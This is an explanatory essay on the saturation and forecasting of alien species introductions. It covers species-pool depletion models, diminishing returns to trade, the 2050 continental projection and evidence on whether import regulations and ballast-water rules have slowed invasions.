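The running total of alien species cannot climb for ever, because the world has only so many species. Ecologists use the word "saturation" for the levelling-off itself, but also for three processes that could slow the climb. The supply of suitable species may run out (pool depletion). The receiving region may fill up, so that newcomers either fail or replace species that already live there. Or each extra shipload of goods may bring fewer new species than the last (diminishing returns to trade). These processes affect the first-record rate and the cumulative number differently:

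| Process | First-record rate | Cumulative number of first records |
|---|---|---|
| The source pool runs out | Falls towards zero in the end, but can rise for a long time first if arrivals increase | Levels off at the size of the pool |
| The region is full and newcomers fail | Falls towards zero, although new species keep arriving | Levels off while many candidates remain |
| The region is full and newcomers replace residents | Can stay high | Keeps rising, although the number of species living there does not |
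| Extra trade brings fewer new species | Falls relative to trade, but can still rise from year to year if trade grows fast enough | May or may not level off |

Diminishing returns can also result from the other processes. If a country has already received most of the beetle species that travel in wooden crates, another thousand crates will bring few new ones.

### How a pool runs out

Suppose that *X* species could establish in a country, that each is equally likely to be the next to arrive, and that every arrival succeeds. The chance that one arrival does not belong to a particular species is 1 − 1/*X*. The chance that none of *n* arrivals belongs to it is (1 − 1/*X*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*n*/*X*) when *X* is large. The expected number of different species after *n* arrivals is therefore about

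*X*(1 − e^(−*n*/*X*))

Now let *X* be 1,000, and let trade grow so that arrivals double from each period to the next:

| Period | Arrivals | New species | Share of arrivals that are new species | Pool used up by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 95% | 10% |
| 2 | 200 | 164 | 82% | 26% |
| 3 | 400 | 244 | 61% | 50% |
| 4 | 800 | 273 | 34% | 78% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 178 | 11% | 95% |

By the end of the third period, half the pool has gone and the rate is close to its peak, but a forecaster who had seen only the counts of new species (95, 164, 244) would probably expect more than 300 in the next period. A rising rate therefore does not show that the limit is far off. The share of arrivals that are new species falls from the start, so it gives an earlier warning, but calculating it requires also counting the arrivals that bring no new species.

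Real species differ in how likely they are to arrive, and this can mislead a forecaster in the opposite direction. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 species are common stowaways that account for 90% of arrivals, while the other 900 share the remaining 10%. If 100 individuals arrive in every period, the first period brings 69 new species and the fourth only 14. The record appears to be levelling off, yet about 864 of the 1,000 species have still not arrived, and they would come faster if trade grew.

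Both examples also keep *X* fixed, which may be reasonable for beetles over a few decades but not for AI systems, since developers can keep designing new ones.

### The 2017 colonization model

Seebens and colleagues explored pool depletion with the mainland-and-island simulation that accompanied their 2017 analysis. At each time step, one randomly chosen individual crosses to the island with probability *P*(*t*), which can change over time. Mainland abundances follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), so a few species are very common and most are rare. In the basic version, one individual is enough for a species to establish.

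The team ran the simulation for nine mainlands with between 100 and 100,000 species, with *P*(*t*) rising exponentially. The time at which the island's total levelled off depended strongly on the number of mainland species. This makes forecasting difficult, because small and large pools can look alike for a long time. In the equal-chance formula, 500 arrivals yield about 488 species from a pool of 10,000 and about 499 from a pool of 100,000, a difference no survey could detect.

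A single beetle or bird rarely founds a population, since it needs a mate and sometimes a group. Ecologists call this disadvantage of small numbers an Allee effect. In a second version of the simulation, a species established only if more than ten of its individuals arrived within 1,000 time steps. This threshold delayed the accumulation of species but barely changed the shape of the curve, and higher thresholds lengthened the delay. The delay was longest for the most diverse mainlands, because successive arrivals from them usually belonged to different species, so any one species seldom reached the threshold in time.

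The model assumes that the simulated island never fills up. Seebens and colleagues concede that this may be a strong assumption, but defend it by citing studies that found no region saturated with species. The model can therefore show what pool depletion would look like, but it cannot test whether regions have limits of their own. Seebens and colleagues also conclude that without understanding what has driven past invasions, researchers can do little more than extrapolate trends, with high uncertainty.

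### Species with no history as aliens

Nobody has a worldwide count of arrivals, but first records are a partial substitute. A country's first record may be of a species that is already alien elsewhere, such as the harlequin ladybird in Switzerland, or of one never before recorded as alien. Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues call the second kind an emerging alien species in *Global rise in emerging alien species results from increased accessibility* (2018). Every alien species is emerging only once, at its first record as an alien anywhere. If a fixed pool were running out, emerging species should make up a shrinking share of first records, just as new species made up a shrinking share of arrivals in the table above.

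The team examined 45,984 first records of 16,019 established species from 1500 to 2005. The share of emerging species had generally fallen, but less than the team expected from the rapid growth in first records. For vascular plants, mammals and fishes, it had stayed constant for about 150 years. Emerging species still made up a quarter of all first records in 2000–2005.

To estimate the size of the species pool behind these records, the team simulated the history of each group. For each year, the simulation drew as many species from a log-normal pool as there were real first records, and counted those it had not drawn before. The team then found the pool size that best reproduced the real numbers of emerging species. They call this the candidate species pool, and it contains only species with a good chance of becoming alien somewhere.

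A pool of constant size reproduced the general decline in the share, but not the long stable periods for plants and mammals. The team therefore let the pool grow or shrink over time, with two turning points, and fitted their dates and sizes to the data. The best-fitting pools grew in all eight groups, especially in the twentieth century. In six of the groups, the model with a changing pool accounted for at least 80% of the variation in the share of emerging species.

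| Group | Emerging species among first records, 2000–2005 | Largest estimated pool | Part of the pool already established somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molluscs | 1 in 2 | 1,289 | 34% |
| Other invertebrates | 1 in 2 | 3,268 | 24% |
| Crustaceans | 1 in 3 | 1,565 | 27% |
| Vascular plants | 1 in 3 | 26,048 | 28% |
| Insects | 1 in 4 | 20,611 | 24% |
| Fishes | 1 in 4 | 1,354 | 35% |
| Mammals | 1 in 4 | 499 | 50% |
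| Birds | 1 in 16 | 625 | 65% |

These pools are probably too small, because the database lacks many known alien species. When the team scaled them up to match fuller lists, the plant pool rose to 47,029 species and the bird pool to 1,494. The larger pools contain about 1% of the world's mollusc species and 16% of its mammal species. The team call all these figures rough estimates. *Projecting the continental accumulation of alien species through to 2050* (Seebens, Bacher and colleagues, 2020), a later forecast, uses pools of this kind as an upper limit.

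A growing pool can turn a slowdown in new species into a sharp rise. In the worked example, 223 of the 1,000 species had not arrived by the end of the fourth period, and the fifth brought 178 of them. If a new trade route had added another 1,000 species to the pool just before the fifth period, the same 1,600 arrivals would have included about 674 new species.

Seebens and colleagues suggest several reasons why the real pools have grown. Trade networks have reached regions that once exported little. New routes of introduction have opened, such as the pet trade and changing fashions in what people keep or plant. Changes to land and climate may also let species establish themselves where they would previously have died. The team argue that imports alone would not explain the pattern, because more imports from the same places should use up a fixed pool faster.

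The evidence for these causes is limited. The team ran a regression on up to eight possible drivers, and import values helped to predict first records of emerging species in six of the eight groups. Land use was also a predictor in many groups, though the kind of land use varied, and botanic gardens were a predictor for plants. But the regression could not include the size of the pool of candidate species, and it explained almost none of the variation for fishes and insects. Nobody counted the candidate species, and the team inferred the pool's growth from the same first records that this growth is supposed to explain.

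The share of emerging species could also stay high because biologists describe new species at different rates in different groups. The team mention these differences, which may partly account for the late rise in invertebrate records. Spread between countries lowers the share, even if the pool is nearly untouched, because it adds first records of species that are not emerging. The team think this matters little, since 58% of species have only one first record, but it may matter for the most widespread species, such as the domestic pigeon, which has first records in 197 regions.

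This probably matters most for birds. The team attribute the low share of emerging birds partly to trade in a limited set of species, such as those people in Asia buy to release as a religious act, so the bird pool may not be close to exhaustion. Birds from Central and South America are already becoming more common in Asian markets, and many of them have never established outside their native range.

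First records of mammals fell after 1950, but the share of emerging species among them stayed constant, which suggests that people were introducing fewer mammals of all kinds. If the main reason were depletion of the small pool of mammal species, which Seebens and colleagues mention in their 2025 review, that share should have fallen. However, mammals have few records, and the 2018 model fitted them worse than any other group.

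### Fewer new species per unit of trade

Economists and ecologists have looked for depletion by comparing species with imports. In *Forecasting Biological Invasions with Increasing International Trade* (2003), Levine and D'Antonio plotted the total number of alien insect, mollusc and plant pathogen species in the United States against the cumulative value of the country's imports. The curves became less steep, so later imports had brought fewer new species per dollar than earlier ones. They compared this to sampling a field, where an ecologist's first nets catch the common insects and later nets mostly catch the same species.

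The researchers who documented diminishing returns still predicted hundreds more species when they combined the curves with expected growth in trade. Times Higher Education reported their forecast of a 16–24% rise by 2020, which included 492 insects, 34 plant pathogens and 18 molluscs.

Trading partners can be at different points on such a curve. Costello, Springborn and colleagues (2007), in *Unintended biological invasions*, modelled imports by region, because regions differ both in their species and in how long they have traded. Their model also allowed for the delay between a species' establishment and its discovery. In a summary of the work, Springborn, Costello and McAusland (2008) state that total introductions from some regions, though not necessarily all, rose proportionally less than total trade. One more shipment from an old trading partner may therefore carry less risk than one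 from a new partner, even if the old partner has supplied more species so far.

The best of several curves that Levine and D'Antonio tested has the same form as the import curve of the 2017 analysis, but it describes a different quantity. It is *S* = *S*max × *I* / (*B* + *I*), where *S* is the total number of species, *I* is total imports to date, and *S*max and *B* are constants. As imports grow, the total approaches the ceiling *S*max and new species stop coming. In the version that Seebens and colleagues fitted, the ceiling applies to the yearly rate, so even with unlimited trade a country would keep gaining species at that maximum rate. The flattening in the 2017 paper therefore doesn't contradict its title.

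Liebhold, Brockerhoff and Kimberley (2017), in *Depletion of heterogeneous source species pools predicts future invasion rates*, studied bark beetles of the subfamily Scolytinae, which feed on trees and travel mainly in wooden packaging. Specialists have catalogued these beetles well, so the researchers could count the source pools instead of inferring them. Europe has 225 species, of which 16 had established in the United States, and Asia has 655, of which 32 had established. Levine and D'Antonio's curve, fitted to the same invasions, gave ceilings of about 21 European and 42 Asian species. According to the curve, three-quarters of the eventual invasions had already happened, although more than nine-tenths of the species had not established.

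Unequal abundance explains the contradiction. From 1949, inspectors at American ports made 5,888 interceptions of European bark beetles that they could identify to species. One species accounted for 1,140 of them, and 156 of the 225 species were never intercepted. Once the few commonly transported species have established, the rest arrive so rarely that the curve flattens even though almost all the species in the pool have yet to establish.

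Liebhold and colleagues built this into a general version of the depletion formula. The probability that species *i* has established after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^[(*W*₁*N*ᵢ)^*c* + (*W*₂*N*ᵢ)^*c* + … + (*W*ₜ*N*ᵢ)^*c*]

Here *N*ᵢ is how common the species is among travellers, relative to the most common species, and *W*₁, *W*₂, … are the yearly volumes of trade. The constant *p* is the chance that the most common species establishes in a year when *W* is 1. The exponent *c* is 1 if every individual has the same chance of founding a population, and greater than 1 if there is an Allee effect. The expected total is the sum of these probabilities over all species. If all species are equally common and *c* is 1, the sum reduces to the simple formula above.

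The researchers first ran the model with invented species pools, adjusting each run so that 50 species had established after 200 years. When trade was constant, the rate of new establishments fell even if those 50 species were only a sixteenth of the pool. When trade grew, the rate stayed constant or rose, although the pool was shrinking too.

An Allee effect strengthened the slowdown under constant trade but only delayed accumulation in the 2017 simulation, and the two results are compatible. When trade is constant in Liebhold's model, doubling *c* is equivalent to doubling the spread of the log-normal distribution, so rare species fall even further behind common ones. In the 2017 simulation, arrivals grew exponentially, which gave rare species a better chance of eventually passing the threshold.

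Liebhold and colleagues' model fitted the record of real beetle invasions better than Levine and D'Antonio's curve did. In the best fit, a species one standard deviation below the middle of the distribution would be about 170 times rarer than the middle one. In the port interceptions, that factor was only about 20 to 40. The researchers think the gap reflects differences in the beetles' ability to settle. Inspectors often catch the European spruce bark beetle, *Ips typographus*, but it has never established in North America, perhaps because it must gather in large numbers to overcome a tree.

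A wide spread would also affect the 2018 pool estimates, because Seebens and colleagues assumed a much narrower one, with a factor of about three. Their pools cover the whole world rather than one trade route, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if common species dominate the traffic more than they assumed, repeat records are weaker evidence that the pool is small, and the true pools are larger than they estimated.

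The beetles are also a documented case of a new source opening up. Europe supplied most of the early invasions. After American imports from Asia grew, beetles from Asia followed, and by about 1950 they outnumbered the European ones. Arrivals of new European species had meanwhile slowed slightly, but they sped up again between 1985 and 2005, so the earlier slowdown was not the start of saturation.

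If imports kept growing by 34% a decade, as they had in the past, the beetle model implied roughly steady additions of new species for the rest of the century, while the older curve implied very few. Neither forecast accounted for recent rules on treating wooden packaging. Historical evidence shows diminishing returns to trade for some groups, but trade has grown enough to offset them.

### Whether regions fill up

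A country could stop gaining species, even if many that could still arrive remained abroad, because its habitats had no room for them. *The myth of plant species saturation* (Stohlgren, Barnett and colleagues, 2008) defines two ways in which a flora might be saturated. New species might fail because of competition or other interactions with the plants already there, or they might establish only as fast as other species died out locally. The researchers found neither in the United States. In state, regional and national floras, new alien plants outnumbered local extinctions by about 24 to 1. In the Pacific Northwest, the counties with the most native plant species had become increasingly invaded over the past century, which counts against the idea that a flora with many species has little room for more.

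The ecologist Harrison questioned how far these conclusions reach. Stohlgren, Flather and colleagues (2008) replied in *Rejoinder to Harrison (2008)* that both sides agree that invasions have so far led to few extinctions of native plants in areas between the size of a county and that of a state. They disagree about other scales. Scale matters because a square metre of meadow has space for only so many plants, while a county contains roadsides, riverbanks and gardens that a new species can occupy even if every meadow is full. First records refer to countries and large islands, which are closer in size to the areas where the two sides agree than to a patch of meadow.

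Sax and Gaines, in *Species invasions and extinction* (2008), found that the number of naturalised (established) plant species had risen at a constant rate on many individual islands. These islands showed neither saturation nor acceleration, although they might be expected to fill up sooner because they are small and isolated. The ratio of naturalised to native plants had also changed steadily for nearly two centuries, and Sax and Gaines infer that many more species will become naturalised. If trade with the islands was growing, each unit of trade may have brought fewer new plants, but the historical totals alone cannot establish that.

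Some early invaders may even make a region easier to invade. Liebhold and colleagues cite earlier research in which established aliens lowered a habitat's resistance and so contributed to faster arrivals. In that case a region would move away from its limit, at least for a time.

The main reason for doubt is that extinction can be slow. A native tree may live for centuries after competitors have begun to kill all its seedlings. Ecologists call losses that are under way but not yet complete an extinction debt. Suppose a county with 1,000 native plant species gains 240 aliens in a century and loses 10 natives, the same ratio of 24 to 1. It now has 1,230 species and appears to have room for more. But if another 230 natives survive only as old trees or shrinking patches, and die out over the next two centuries, the county will return to 1,000 species, which would mean it was already full before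 the aliens arrived.

Seebens and colleagues accept that the rise in regional species numbers may be temporary for this reason. They expect regions eventually to have more species than in the past, but fewer natives and more aliens. The world would have fewer species, because many natives, particularly on islands, live nowhere else. Ecologists would need to know how many native populations are still replacing themselves to tell a region with spare room from one with a large extinction debt. *Species invasions and extinction* lists time-lags to extinction among the gaps in research.

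Even a large extinction debt would not by itself stop first records. If newcomers replace natives one for one, each newcomer still adds a record, so the cumulative total keeps rising even though the region has no more species than before. The total would level off only if newcomers began failing to establish, and the studies of American counties and states found no general sign of that.

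## The projection to 2050, and places where arrivals slowed

Most regions show no sign of filling up, and the pools of candidate species seem to be growing, so the simplest forecast is that new alien species will keep arriving much as before. Seebens, Bacher and colleagues estimated how many alien species each of eight continents would gain between 2005 and 2050 if the processes behind past invasions continued unchanged. Their business-as-usual scenario leaves out new border controls, new kinds of transport and sudden changes in climate or land use, so it is a baseline for judging the effects of such changes.

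The team counted each species once per continent, at its first record there. A beetle that established in Belgium and later turned up in Switzerland would count once for Europe, whereas the main 2017 analysis would have counted it twice. The data covered 15,628 species in seven groups. Vascular plants made up 54% of the first records, and arthropods other than crustaceans (mostly insects) made up 28%. Europe had 38% of the records and Tropical Asia only 2%.

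### Five steps

The team carried out the same five steps for each combination of group and continent.

The researchers began by moving each first record to an earlier year, to allow for the lag between a species' arrival and its detection. Data on past search effort are scarce, so they assumed that effort had grown exponentially since 1500 and that the longest lag had shrunk from 100 years in 1500 to five years in 2005. This made the recent rise in records less steep and the forecast more conservative, but the lags remain a guess.

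Next, they counted the records in five-year blocks, making two series for each combination. One contained all first records, including species that had already reached another country on the same continent. The other contained only species new to the continent.

In the third step, they estimated the pool of candidate species with the 2018 study's method. They adjusted an imaginary pool until random draws from it produced new species about as fast as they appeared in the real records. They again tried both a pool of fixed size and one whose size could change over time, following three connected straight lines.

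The fourth step extended the pool and the first-record rate to 2050. The team continued the pool along its last straight line and fitted six curves to the rate from 1800 onwards: the five from the 2017 analysis and a power law, *y* = *at*^*b*. They kept the curve with the best score on Akaike's criterion, or the simplest if several scored nearly as well. They accepted a curve that rises and then falls only if records had already been falling between 1985 and 2005, so that a noisy series would not produce a false decline. The model can therefore hardly project a decline that had not begun by 2005, unless the pool runs low.

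Finally, they ran the draws forward to 2050. For plants, birds and fishes, they scaled the results so that the 2005 totals matched fuller lists of alien species. They repeated the procedure 100 times for each combination, because the lags and the draws are partly random. Some series were too short, sparse or flat to use. The paper reports projections for 38 of the 56 possible combinations, although its results table has 40 entries.

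The pool limits how many species a continent can gain, but the estimated pools grew over time for every group and continent except mammals in Temperate Asia and birds in Australasia, and the model extends that growth in a straight line. The largest arthropod pools exceeded 100,000 species, while the 2018 study estimated the global insect pool at about 20,600 before scaling it up. Such a large pool hardly slows the accumulation of species, so the arthropod forecast probably depends mostly on which curve the team fitted to past records.

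### How well the model predicted 1950–2005

To test the model, the team gave it only the records up to 1950 and compared its predictions for 1950–2005 with what biologists had recorded. They measured its accuracy by the relative absolute error, which is usually the sum of the model's absolute errors divided by the sum for a forecast that always gives the average. A perfect model scores 0, and a model only as accurate as that forecast scores 1. For example, if a continent gained 10, 20 and 30 species in three successive periods, a constant forecast of 20 would be wrong by 20 species in total. A model that predicted 12, 18 and 24 would be wrong by 10, so its relative absolute error would be 0.5.

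The version the team chose had a mean error of 0.78, meaning its error was about 22% lower than that of a constant prediction. The gain is modest, but the comparison may be harsh because the usual formula sets the constant to the average of the period being predicted, which nobody in 1950 could have known.

Seebens, Bacher and colleagues compared four versions of the model. The two with a pool of fixed size had mean errors of 0.90 and 0.88. The third let the pool change over time and held the future first-record rate at its average for the previous 50 years, which reduced the mean error to 0.78. The fourth and most flexible version also let the pool change, but extended the rate along a fitted curve. They describe this version as the best of the four, but report the same mean error and spread for it as for the third.

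One of the two figures may be a misprint. If both are right, all the improvement came from letting the pool change, and the fitted curves added nothing on average. The team also report that 40% of the runs with the most flexible version had an error below 0.75, compared with 16% for one of the fixed-pool versions. The text does not give this share for the version with a changing pool and a constant rate, which is needed to judge whether the fitted curves helped. The test therefore supports the forecast that species will keep arriving, but gives little reason to prefer an accelerating rate over a steady one.

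The error for 2005–2050 is probably higher than 0.78. The team used the test that produced this figure to choose between versions of the model and between blocks of one to 15 years, and to exclude combinations with an error above 1. A model chosen this way usually does somewhat worse on new data, because part of its success on the test was luck.

Accuracy also varied between groups. Errors were mostly below 0.5 for Europe and for vascular plants, but often between 0.75 and 1 for mammals and birds. The team exempted mammals from the rule about errors above 1 because their records turned from rising to falling at about the time the test began. The exemption matters because the fall in mammals is the clearest downturn in the database, and the model could not have predicted it from earlier records. The model would probably also fail to predict a future downturn caused by new laws or a change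 in what people want to import.

### What the 36% means

The paper's best-known result is that the number of alien species per continent will rise by 36% on average between 2005 and 2050. The averages for single continents vary widely:

| Continent | Average increase | Lowest and highest group | Species added (plants, birds, fishes and arthropods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 64% | 13% and 100% | 2,543 |
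| Temperate Asia | 50% | 0% and 117% | 1,597 |
| Southern America | 49% | 16% and 99% | 1,391 |
| Africa | 39% | 14% and 51% | 767 |
| Tropical Asia | 30% | 10% and 67% | 360 |
| Northern America | 23% | 6% and 42% | 1,484 |
| Pacific Islands | 21% | 0% and 56% | 132 |
| Australasia | 16% | 5% and 28% | 1,286 |

Each percentage in the second column is an average over groups, and the 36% is an average of those averages, so small groups count as much as large ones. In Europe, the model projects that alien crustaceans will double, adding 273 species, and that alien plants will increase by 24%, adding 997. The plants lower Europe's average and the crustaceans raise it, even though the plants add more species.

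Dividing each projected gain by its percentage gives the approximate number of species in 2005. Using those numbers to weight every species equally gives an increase, for the four groups in the last column, of about 40% in Europe and about 24% across all eight continents. The 24% is not a worldwide figure, because a species that reaches three continents counts three times.

The 36% is an average across eight continental regions, as Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues describe it in their 2025 review, but some accounts present it as a worldwide increase. Seebens himself does so in a summary published by the Centre for Invasion Biology, a South African research centre with associates among the paper's co-authors, and *Capacity of countries to reduce biological invasions* calls it a global increase in the number of established species. For the world as a whole, the IPBES figure of about 200 new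 species a year may be a better guide. If that rate held for 45 years, it would add 9,000 species, about a quarter of the 37,000 that IPBES counts.

A 36% increase also does not require arrivals to speed up. Spread evenly over 45 years, it amounts to 0.8% of the 2005 total each year. A continent with 1,000 alien species in 2005 would reach 1,360 in 2050 by gaining eight a year.

The evidence for acceleration comes from a separate comparison of projected gains for 2005–2050 with recorded gains for 1960–2005. Arthropods and birds would gain more species than before, while mammals and fishes would gain fewer. In Europe, gains would be larger for every group except mammals. In Australasia, they would be consistently smaller. The test on 1950–2005 did not clearly favour the fitted curves over a constant rate, so these claims about acceleration are less secure than the claim that totals will rise.

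The largest percentage increases need particular caution because they can start from very small numbers. The paper's highest projected increase is for arthropods in Temperate Asia, at 117%, or 445 species. This implies that only about 380 species were present in 2005, in a region that includes China and Japan. The true number was probably much higher, which would make 445 more species a smaller percentage increase.

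Incomplete records may also exaggerate Europe's lead. The first-record database contains 94% of the alien plants that other sources list for Europe, but only 45% for Temperate Asia, 43% for Northern America and 26% for Africa. The team corrected for this in plants, birds and fishes, but had no suitable lists for arthropods, which account for 1,072 of Europe's 2,543 projected species. Asia and Africa may therefore gain many insects that are missing from the projection.

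The model projects almost complete saturation for plants and fishes on the Pacific Islands, with an increase of 1% for plants and none for fishes. This seems to conflict with the steady accumulation of plants that Sax and Gaines found on many individual islands. The conflict may come from how species are counted, because a plant that spreads from Hawaii to Samoa adds a species to Samoa but none to the Pacific Islands as a whole.

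Across 100 runs, leaving out the most extreme, the paper projects increases of 65% to 84% for European arthropods, 15% to 124% for South American arthropods, and 0% to 167% for European mammals. These ranges show how much the result depends on the random steps. Every run assumes that past trends continue, so the true uncertainty is wider.

### Evidence since 2005 and newer forecasts

By 2026, 21 of the projection's 45 years have passed. If additions were steady, the average continent would have gained about 17 of the projected 36 percentage points. Nobody appears to have published a systematic check of the projection, and one would be difficult because new records are reported late and old ones are still being found. A fair test would need to use the same kinds of sources as the projection and wait until records for the years in question were nearly complete.

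The 2025 review offers weaker evidence. It finds that the rate of new records has risen for every group except mammals, which agrees with the projection for most groups but not for fishes. However, a rising rate is compatible with many totals for 2050. The review also warns that researchers lack both robust models for projecting invasions and scenarios that cover a plausible range of futures.

A newer paper, *Capacity of countries to reduce biological invasions*, argues that without effective controls, the number of established alien species could rise by far more than the 36% projected under business as usual. It cites forecasts that demand for freight will grow three- to sevenfold from 2015 to 2050. A larger rise is plausible, but arrivals need not grow as fast as freight. For insects and molluscs, each additional unit of imports has historically brought fewer new species than the last.

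Other models forecast where species could live. *The global geography of plant invasion risk* mapped suitable climates and land for 9,701 plant species that have already established outside their native range. At present, 33.9% of the world's land suits at least a tenth of them. By the end of the century, this would rise to 37.7% under mild changes in climate and land use, and to 36.6% under severe changes. The most suitable areas would also shift towards cooler regions and away from hot, dry ones. Climate change may therefore alter where these plants spread more than it alters the total area suitable for them. The study does not estimate how many new species people will transport.

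Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues also cite a forecast of saturation for crop pathogens. If current trends continue, by 2050 the main crop-producing countries will have nearly all the crop pathogens they can get. This could happen even while the total number of alien species keeps rising, because the pathogens that attack a limited set of crops form a much smaller pool than all the world's insects.

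### Rules on what people may import

The business-as-usual assumption is strongest if regulation has rarely changed the rate of arrivals. Seebens, Bacher and colleagues found that continental trends stayed surprisingly stable through the political and economic upheavals of the twentieth century. But they acknowledge that counting by continent in five-year blocks may hide changes in particular places. Several governments have tried to reduce arrivals, and in some of those places the number of new records fell.

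New Zealand adopted its Biosecurity Act in 1993. In their 2017 analysis, Seebens and colleagues describe it as the strictest and most comprehensive national law of its kind, and report that first records of vascular plants there clearly dropped in the 1990s. They attribute the drop to the country's list of permitted species. Any species not on the list needs a full risk assessment before it can be imported.

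Most other comprehensive regulations rely on lists of banned species. At the time of the 2017 paper, these included the regulations in Japan, Australia, South Africa, the United States and the European Union. An unfamiliar species can enter under a banned list until someone adds it, whereas a permitted list keeps it out until someone approves it.

Suppose nurseries want to import 1,000 new plant species. Twenty of these would turn out to be harmful, and 12 of the 20 have already caused damage elsewhere. A banned list that names those 12 would let in the other eight. A permitted list would hold back all 1,000 until assessors had examined them. If the assessors correctly judged 90% of both the harmful and the harmless plants, they would admit two harmful plants and refuse 98 harmless ones. The country would have fewer invaders than with the banned list, but it would pay for 1,000 assessments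 and lose some useful plants.

A banned list works best against species that have caused trouble before. Emerging alien species have no such history, and the 2017 team note that many recent arrivals had caused no known problems in their country of origin or were unknown to science. A permitted list avoids this weakness only for species that somebody asks to import, so it offers much less protection against accidental arrivals, such as a beetle larva inside a crate.

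The evidence from New Zealand is weaker than the reasoning behind its list. The 2017 paper gives no figures in its main text for the rates before and after the Act, and calls for more detailed studies of specific regulations. Only a few years separate 1993 from the end of the decade, and reporting delays would have lowered the counts for those years.

The drop was also faster than we would expect from a law that stopped new imports. A garden plant can take decades to escape and form a wild population, so many of the plants that botanists first found growing wild in the 1990s had probably entered New Zealand long before the Act. The Act may still have worked quickly on some plants, but a temporary fall in searching or reporting could produce the same drop.

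The low projection for Australasia does not settle whether strict border controls slow arrivals. Australia and New Zealand both have such controls, and the continent's average projected increase of 16% is the lowest of any. But birds, mammals and arthropods bring that average down. The model projects a 28% increase in alien plants there, higher than in Europe, even though plants are the group that New Zealand's list should affect most.

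Arrivals of some insect groups in the United States fell after the Plant Quarantine Act of 1912, but some of that decline may be part of the worldwide lull in insect records that Bonnamour and colleagues linked to reduced trade. The First World War began two years after the Act, and the Great Depression followed.

The differences between insects are some evidence that the law worked, since a general fall in trade should have reduced arrivals of all kinds. The evidence would be stronger if the trade in live plants had stayed steady while arrivals of the insects that travel on them fell. The 2017 paper does not report whether this happened, and it gives no arrival rates from before and after the law.

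Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues report that in South Africa, introductions of freshwater fish fell after the 1950s while introductions of invertebrates generally rose. A general decline in trade or in biological surveys would probably have lowered both, so something specific to fish seems to have changed. The new legislation is the most likely cause, though anglers may also have lost interest in new species for unrelated reasons.

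Elsewhere in Africa, a fall in records may not reflect a fall in arrivals. New detections of alien fungal diseases of plants have declined across the continent since the 1980s, while records of alien fungi have increased worldwide. The review attributes the decline to low research effort. A government that used such records to judge its border controls might conclude that they were working when the country had too few plant pathologists to detect new diseases.

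Rules requiring treatment of wooden packaging should be a better test for accidental arrivals. Heating or fumigating a crate can kill the bark beetles in it, whatever their species, so the rules don't depend on a list of species. But the records behind the projection stop in 2005, too early to measure the rules' effect. A sound evaluation would compare infestations per crate before and after treatment became compulsory, then check whether fewer beetle species established. Any drop in established species would take longer to appear because of the detection lag.

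### Ballast water in the Great Lakes

The strongest evidence that regulation slows arrivals comes from the Great Lakes of North America. Ships carrying little cargo take on ballast water for stability and pump it out when they load. This water can contain animals, plants and microbes from the last port. The modern seaway to the Atlantic opened in 1959, and Ricciardi and MacIsaac (2022), in *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion*, attribute 65% of the invasions in the Great Lakes and St Lawrence basin since then to ballast water.

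Starting in 1993, ships were required to exchange their ballast water in mid-ocean, but invasions continued because the requirement did not apply to every ship. Canada in 2006 and the United States in 2008 then required all transoceanic ships to flush their tanks with seawater, so that even partly filled tanks would contain water with at least 30 grams of salt per kilogram. Flushing washes organisms out, and the salt kills many of the freshwater species that remain. Inspectors enforced this by checking ships' records and testing the salinity of their tanks.

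According to McGill University's announcement of the study, reported invasions have fallen by 85% since 2008, to their lowest rate in two centuries, but Ricciardi and MacIsaac date the decline from 2006. If the basin had been gaining two species a year, it would now gain about one every three years.

The case has strengths that the New Zealand one lacks. Researchers compared ballast tanks before and after flushing and found fewer organisms and fewer species in the flushed tanks, so they could check the rule's effect on the ships as well as on the lakes. The 1993 rule also failed to reduce invasions, which declined only after the rules covered all transoceanic ships. If a general increase in public concern about invasive species had caused the decline, invasions might have fallen after the 1993 rule too.

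However, the reported 85% fall in invasions is larger than the 65% share attributed to ballast water. At that share, stopping every ballast-water invasion would have cut the total by only 65%, provided that all other sources stayed the same. Ballast water may have caused a larger share in the years just before 2006 than over the whole period since 1959. Arrivals by other routes may also have declined, biologists may have searched less, or chance may have played a part, since the number of species involved is small.

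The detection lag also makes the sudden fall harder to explain. Even if every arrival had stopped in 2006, biologists would have kept finding species already there. For discoveries over the next 15 years to average 85% below their old rate, biologists would have had to find about 30% of the hidden species each year. That is far more than the 2% in the earlier worked example, but it may be possible in the Great Lakes, which Holeck and colleagues (2004) describe as perhaps the best-studied freshwater ecosystem in the world. A measure of search effort from before and after 2006 would help settle this.

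A drop in ship traffic could also have contributed. If fewer transoceanic ships entered the lakes after the 2008 financial crisis, invasions might have fallen without any change in the regulations. Comparing invasions per ship, or per tonne of ballast water discharged, would separate the effect of traffic from that of the regulations. According to McGill's announcement, other factors could have contributed, but the regulations were the overwhelming cause. The evidence from the tanks makes it likely that they were at least a major cause.

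The rules do not control every route into the lakes. Aquarium pets, live bait, garden plants, and animals from food markets can bring in new species. Holeck and colleagues had already suggested that canals and accidental releases might become relatively more important. They found that the waters between Lakes Huron and Erie were a hotspot for invasions, even though ships discharged relatively little ballast there.

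### How much regulation could change by 2050

Seebens, Bacher and colleagues expect additional regulation to slow the growth they project, but argue that a significant fall over a large area requires countries to act together. The Great Lakes fit this view, since either country's ships could have brought species into their shared waters. In the Centre for Invasion Biology's summary, Seebens says that preventing all introductions is impossible without severe restrictions on trade, but that stricter rules could reduce the number, particularly in Europe, where existing rules are comparatively lax.

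If the average continent gains alien species at 0.8% of its 2005 total each year, its total will have grown by 20% by 2030. If countries then met the Kunming-Montreal target and immediately halved the rate for all alien species, the increase by 2050 would be 28% instead of 36%. If every continent instead achieved a cut as large as the one reported for the Great Lakes, the increase would still be about 22%, because most of it would have happened before the cut began.

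## How more arrivals become more harm

The harm from new alien species depends on how many arrive, what share of them become harmful, how much damage each one does, how long the damage takes to appear, and whether anyone removes the species afterwards. So if the average continent has 36% more alien species in 2050 than it had in 2005, it won't necessarily suffer 36% more harm.

### A simple model of yearly harm

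Suppose that 200 new alien species establish each year, about the number that IPBES gives for the world. The other values in this example are invented. Ten per cent of the species become harmful, they do so immediately, and each then costs one unit a year. If nobody removes any of them, yearly harm after *t* years is

*H*(*t*) = *A* × *s* × *c* × *t*

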